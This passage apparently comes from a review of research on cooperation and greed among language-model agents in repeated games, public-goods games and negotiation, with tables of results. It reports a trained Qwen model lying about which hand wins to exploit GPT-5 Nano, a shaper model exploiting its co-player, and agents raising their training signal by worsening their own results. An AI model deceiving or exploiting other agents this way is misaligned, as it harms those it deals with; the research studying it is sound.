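| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The overall cooperation rates in the first column depend partly on which co-players each model faced. Opus 4.6 and eight other large models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination. The other sixteen models also played each other. A player with Opus 4.6's two response rates would cooperate about 84% of the time with a co-player that cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, and 49% of the time with one that cooperates in half. A player with GPT-5 Nano's rates would cooperate near 2% of the time with either. The response rates are therefore better evidence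 of a difference between the models than the overall rates are.

Cooperation rates also changed between model versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline did not extend to all of OpenAI's models. Newer models may behave differently.

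In the last round, when defection can no longer bring retaliation, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to round nine but never in round ten. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may simply fail to reason that defection in the last round can't be punished.

### Public goods and shared risks

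Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models that write out long reasoning before answering cooperate more. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could contribute any number of them. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members. If all seven agents were in one group, a contributed token earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.23 to its contributor. Agents could choose a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The paper defines a free-rider as an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

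| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |

All the reasoning models in the table contributed less than the three ordinary ones, and the o1 models often free-rode. But this does not establish that more reasoning causes less cooperation. o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini had only one run each. The experiments also date from January to March 2025, which is old for this field.

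A model may contribute without responding to the dilemma. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models on a game in which six players hold 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, or 20 per player, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. A group that meets the target keeps an average of 20 units each, whatever the value of p. A group that pays nothing keeps an average of 36 each at p = 0.1 but only 4 at p = 0.9. Contributing is therefore good for the group only when p is above 1/2.

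When the models played copies of themselves, all but Grok 4.20 paid about 20 each at every positive risk, and Grok usually paid far more. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when p was 0, though there was nothing to protect. Huynh and colleagues then removed phrases such as "climate account" from the prompt, and in a further test they also added a statement that only the player's own final cash mattered. The table gives the average total paid.

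| Model | p = 0, neutral wording | p = 0, goal stated | p = 0.1, goal stated | p = 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With a stated goal, most models stopped paying when there was no risk (p = 0), but only Luna paid little at low risk and the equal share at high risk. Payments at p = 0 are the clearest sign of a habit, because a strongly risk-averse player might pay 20 at any positive risk. Claude Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly when asked in separate calls which plan earned more at a given risk, but their play did not change.

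Groups of six identical Gemini agents always reached the target. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the Gemini agents had not contributed extra to cover the shortfall. Overcooked and Hanabi showed the same gap between self-play and cross-play, but here it appeared in models that had never trained on the game.

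### Self-play in negotiation

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained a language model on a game whose conflict of interest they could adjust. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, worth at most 10 points in total. They exchange messages, then privately submit the items they want. If the two requests don't add up to the collection, both score zero. When the players' item scores are X and Y, player 1 learns from

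X + λY,

and player 2 from Y + λX. At λ = 0 each cares only about itself, at λ = 1 they share a goal, and at λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

Two copies of GPT-3.5 with the same weights played 500 games. The researchers kept each player's side of a dialogue if that player had scored above average, fine-tuned the model on those dialogues, and repeated this up to ten times.

| Objective | With its copy: before | With its copy: after | With people: before | With people: after |
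|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Joint score (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Most of the gain at λ = 0 came from learning to reach an agreement. The untrained model reached a valid agreement with its copy in 6.8% of games and the trained one in 96.4%. Dividing the scores by these rates gives about 6 points per agreement both before and after training. At λ = 1, the points per agreement also rose, from about 10 to 13. Liao and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned negotiating tactics.

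Training failed in the zero-sum game (λ = −1), where the theory of self-play is strongest. The model got better at reaching agreements with its own copy but did not improve against GPT-4. Rational players have no reason to talk in a two-player zero-sum game, so a method that trains on successful conversations has little to learn from.

The selfish version did not collapse into greed because two players who both ask for everything in this game get nothing. This result is therefore weak evidence about social dilemmas, where a player gains by taking more even when the other player does the same.

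### Three games in which greed pays

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues trained models on three such games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs.

In the second, Split No-Comm, players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, both players can see all the values, and at least one kind of item is worth more to one player than to the other. Each player states how many of each item it wants. If the requests for an item exceed the supply, the program divides it in proportion to them, so a player who asks for everything always gets something.

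The third game, Trust-and-Split, was new. Each of ten coins is worth 10 points to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sees only its own hand. The players send one message each, then request coins under the same proportional rule. They see each other's hands before the next round.

Suppose Alice holds scissors and Bob holds paper. Scissors beats paper, so the coins are worth more to Alice.

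| What happens | Alice's points | Bob's points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest; Alice asks for 10 coins and Bob for 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Both ask for 10 coins and get 5 each | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Bob persuades Alice that his hand wins; he asks for 10 and she asks for 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Only Bob is tempted to be greedy in this round. Asking for coins gains him 5 points and lowers Alice's score by 50. He has a reason to hold back if Alice will do the same when she has the losing hand. In an endless game where one greedy request ended cooperation for good, and each player was equally likely to hold the winning hand, holding back would be worthwhile at any discount factor above 5/27.5, or about 0.18. Piche and colleagues trained with 0.96, so discounting of future rewards cannot explain a failure to cooperate.

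### How plain training ends in greed

The researchers used self-play with one set of weights for both players, and credited each player's moves with that player's own rewards. They updated only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model.

The program also has to judge whether a move did better than expected. The usual approach for language models is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare each reward with the average. In a conversation of many turns, this would mean starting new samples at every turn. Piche and colleagues instead played K complete games with the same random seed, so that all K games dealt the same hands or item values. If Gₖ is the agent's discounted return from a given turn onward in game k, its advantage is

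Aₖ = Gₖ − (average of G over the other K − 1 games).

If four games return 300, 260, 240 and 200, each is compared with the average of the other three, so the moves at that turn get 300 − 233 = +67 in the first game and 200 − 267 = −67 in the last. This group-relative baseline separates good play from lucky hands without training a second network to predict returns. The comparison becomes less precise in later rounds because the games have diverged.

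The Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their rewards started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, Qwen models briefly improved before falling back, while Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. The trained agents in Trust-and-Split still told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins, so their honesty no longer helped anyone.

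Agents trained instead on the sum of both rewards earned the maximum with each other in Trust-and-Split, but greedy agents exploited them completely. Even though training started from models that had learned from human text, Piche and colleagues still faced a choice between selfish learners that defect and altruists that anyone can exploit.

### Reciprocity with Advantage Alignment

Their remedy was Advantage Alignment, which reinforces actions that help the co-player after things have gone well for the agent and discourages them after things have gone badly. They combined it with a buffer of the agent's earlier versions. The agent played against a copy of its current version in half the training games and against an earlier version in the other half. Each version is stored as a small adapter, so keeping many of them takes little storage.

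In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with their copies and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. In Trust-and-Split, they asked for nearly all the coins with a winning hand and almost none with a losing one. When a co-player asked for too many coins with a losing hand, they did the same at their next opportunity, and they returned to cooperating once the co-player did.

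In Split No-Comm, the agents earned about 110 points a round, or 86% of the 127.5 they would earn by cooperating fully. But two greedy players average 82.5, or 65%, since each gets half of everything. The agents therefore captured about 60% of the possible gain over greedy play. Two of the eight runs stayed at the greedy level, which by itself would account for 11 of the 18 points separating the agents from full cooperation.

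Training reached high joint rewards in about six of eight runs. In the failed runs, the probabilities computed during training stopped matching those the model had used to generate its text, so the updates were wrong, and the model often stopped following the required format. The strength of the shaping term, β, also needed tuning. A weak term left the agents greedy, while one that was too strong let them raise their training signal by making their own results worse.

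A separate experiment set β to 0 but kept the buffer of past versions of the agent. In three runs, the agents did not learn to cooperate, so the variety among those versions was not enough. Past versions of a greedy agent are mostly greedy too, so this result fits Weis and colleagues' account, in which the fixed partners must differ in what they reward.

### Learning to exploit a fixed model

A selfish learner can also train against a model that never changes. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-5 Nano in Trust-and-Split, and Qwen began to pull ahead after about 150 training steps. In one published exchange, Qwen misstated which hand beats which, and GPT-5 Nano accepted both the claim and the unfavourable split. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost. Their main test, against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same result over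 three runs. In one exchange, GPT-OSS's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address the possibility that the other player was lying.

The researchers then trained selfish learners against fixed Advantage Alignment agents. The learners ended up cooperating, since cooperation was the best reply to an agent that retaliates. The comparison with GPT-OSS is informative but somewhat uneven, because the Advantage Alignment agents had practiced the game at length, while GPT-OSS had no practice and was set to low reasoning effort. For this test, the researchers also picked the six agents that cooperated best, so the result reflects successful training rather than an average run.

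### One language model shaping another

When two players both keep learning, one can try to shape how the other learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted the approach of M-FOS and SHAPER to gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model. Their method, ShapeLLM, puts the shaper's memory into its prompt, which contains the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome so far, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The co-player's prompt contains only the last moves, and the co-player updates its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper updates only after five episodes, so its reward includes the effects of the co-player's learning.

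Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1.00 each. A shaper earned 3.96 and its co-player 0.10, which means that the shaper defected in nearly every round while the co-player kept cooperating. The co-player earned less than those facing M-FOS or DUOS, and it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by defecting. Its failure to do so may be due as much to how little it still explored as to the shaper's skill. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not reproduce the effect, so the slower updates mattered as well as the extra information.

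The same method could lead to better outcomes. In a stag hunt, ordinary pairs mostly hunted hares and averaged 1.30 each, while pairs with a shaper hunted stags and averaged 3.96 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper brought about mutual cooperation once Garcia Segura and colleagues changed its rewards to make that its best outcome, and the co-player then earned 2.86.

### Moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote the values into the reward and left the learning method alone. Their game paid 4 to a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator. They trained the same small Google model with four rewards:

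- the game's payoff;
- a norm-based reward, which takes away 3 points for defecting on a co-player that cooperated last time and is otherwise zero;
- the sum of both players' payoffs;
- the game's payoff together with the norm's penalty.

When trained only on payoffs, the model defected even against a fixed tit-for-tat player. With these payoffs, cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat at any discount factor above 1/3, so the training probably credited each move only with its immediate payoff, which makes this a poor test of whether language models can discover reciprocity.

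With move-by-move credit, the fourth reward makes tit-for-tat the best policy. If the co-player cooperated on the previous move, defecting yields 4 − 3 = 1 when the co-player cooperates again and 1 − 3 = −2 when it defects, while cooperating yields 3 and 0 respectively. If the co-player defected on the previous move, there is no penalty, and defecting is better by 1. The trained agents learned to avoid defecting against cooperators, and they cooperated about half the time overall. The purely norm-based reward and the joint payoff made agents even more cooperative. A model trained selfishly for 500 episodes and then switched to either of these two rewards largely abandoned its selfish strategy.

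Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games. Models trained on the norm still rarely defected on a cooperator. Those trained on joint payoffs nearly always cooperated, even in a game where defecting produced the larger total, so they had not learned to do what was best for both players. The prompts called the moves "action1" and "action2", and the models transferred their behaviour to the new labels "action3" and "action4". However, their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, so the training had partly taught them to prefer certain words.

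### Models that write their strategies as programs

In another approach, the language model's weights stay fixed and the model improves a program instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) tested this in Gathering and Cleanup. The model writes a Python function that chooses each agent's action, a simulator runs it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) formally describes the same kind of loop. The function takes the full state of the game and the agent's number, and all agents run the same program, so this is strict self-play with code in place of a trained network.

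The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with two kinds of feedback. One gave only the reward, while the other added measures like those from the commons experiments: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In all four combinations of game and model, efficiency was at least as high with the fuller feedback. With Gemini in Cleanup, equality also rose from 0.13 to 0.54. The explanation in the *Beyond Scalar Rewards* abstract is that too little and too much cleaning can produce the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't indicate how the model should change its program.

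With the extra measures, the models wrote programs that sent more agents to clean when pollution was high, and others that divided the orchard into territories without any tagging. The best Gathering program reached an efficiency of 4.59, compared with 0.77 for a Q-learner. That comparison favours the programs because they can see the whole map and call ready-made pathfinding routines.

Writing one program for all the agents also removes most of the dilemma. The model improves the average reward, as a central planner would, and no agent can depart from the plan for its own gain, because none has its own program. The result shows that language models can find efficient divisions of labour, but not how such a program would fare if another owner entered a selfish one.

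### Do the models recognise the game?

A language model may also cooperate or defect because it recognises a famous game and recalls the standard advice. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues raise this objection to tests that state how each action leads to a reward.

The most common defence is to rename the moves. Affonso used random pairs of letters and shuffled their order, and Piche and colleagues used A and B and left out the game's name. But the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 can identify the game by themselves. In sample answers that Affonso prints, models choosing between "Option J" and "Option F" still write about cooperating and describe defection as the dominant strategy. The new labels may have prevented a bias towards a friendly word, but they did not stop these models from recognising the game.

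The possibility that the language models recognized the game does little to weaken the finding that plain training leads to greed. A model that had already learned tit-for-tat would have started out closer to cooperating, but training still led it to defect. Recognition is a stronger objection to the success of Advantage Alignment in the prisoner's dilemma, because training may only have brought out a strategy the model had already learned. As evidence against this, small networks that were not trained on text learned something close to tit-for-tat with the same method, and the language models also learned to reciprocate in Trust-and-Split, a game invented for the study.

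Gupta and colleagues went further and withheld the payoff rules. Their agents harvest from a shared stock that regrows, can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and vote on a group norm. They must infer the consequences of these actions from their own earnings and those of a few others. Like NormGym's arbitrary norms, this guards against recall. But hiding the rules makes failure harder to interpret, because a model may exhaust the stock either because it favors its own gain or because it has misjudged how fast the stock regrows.
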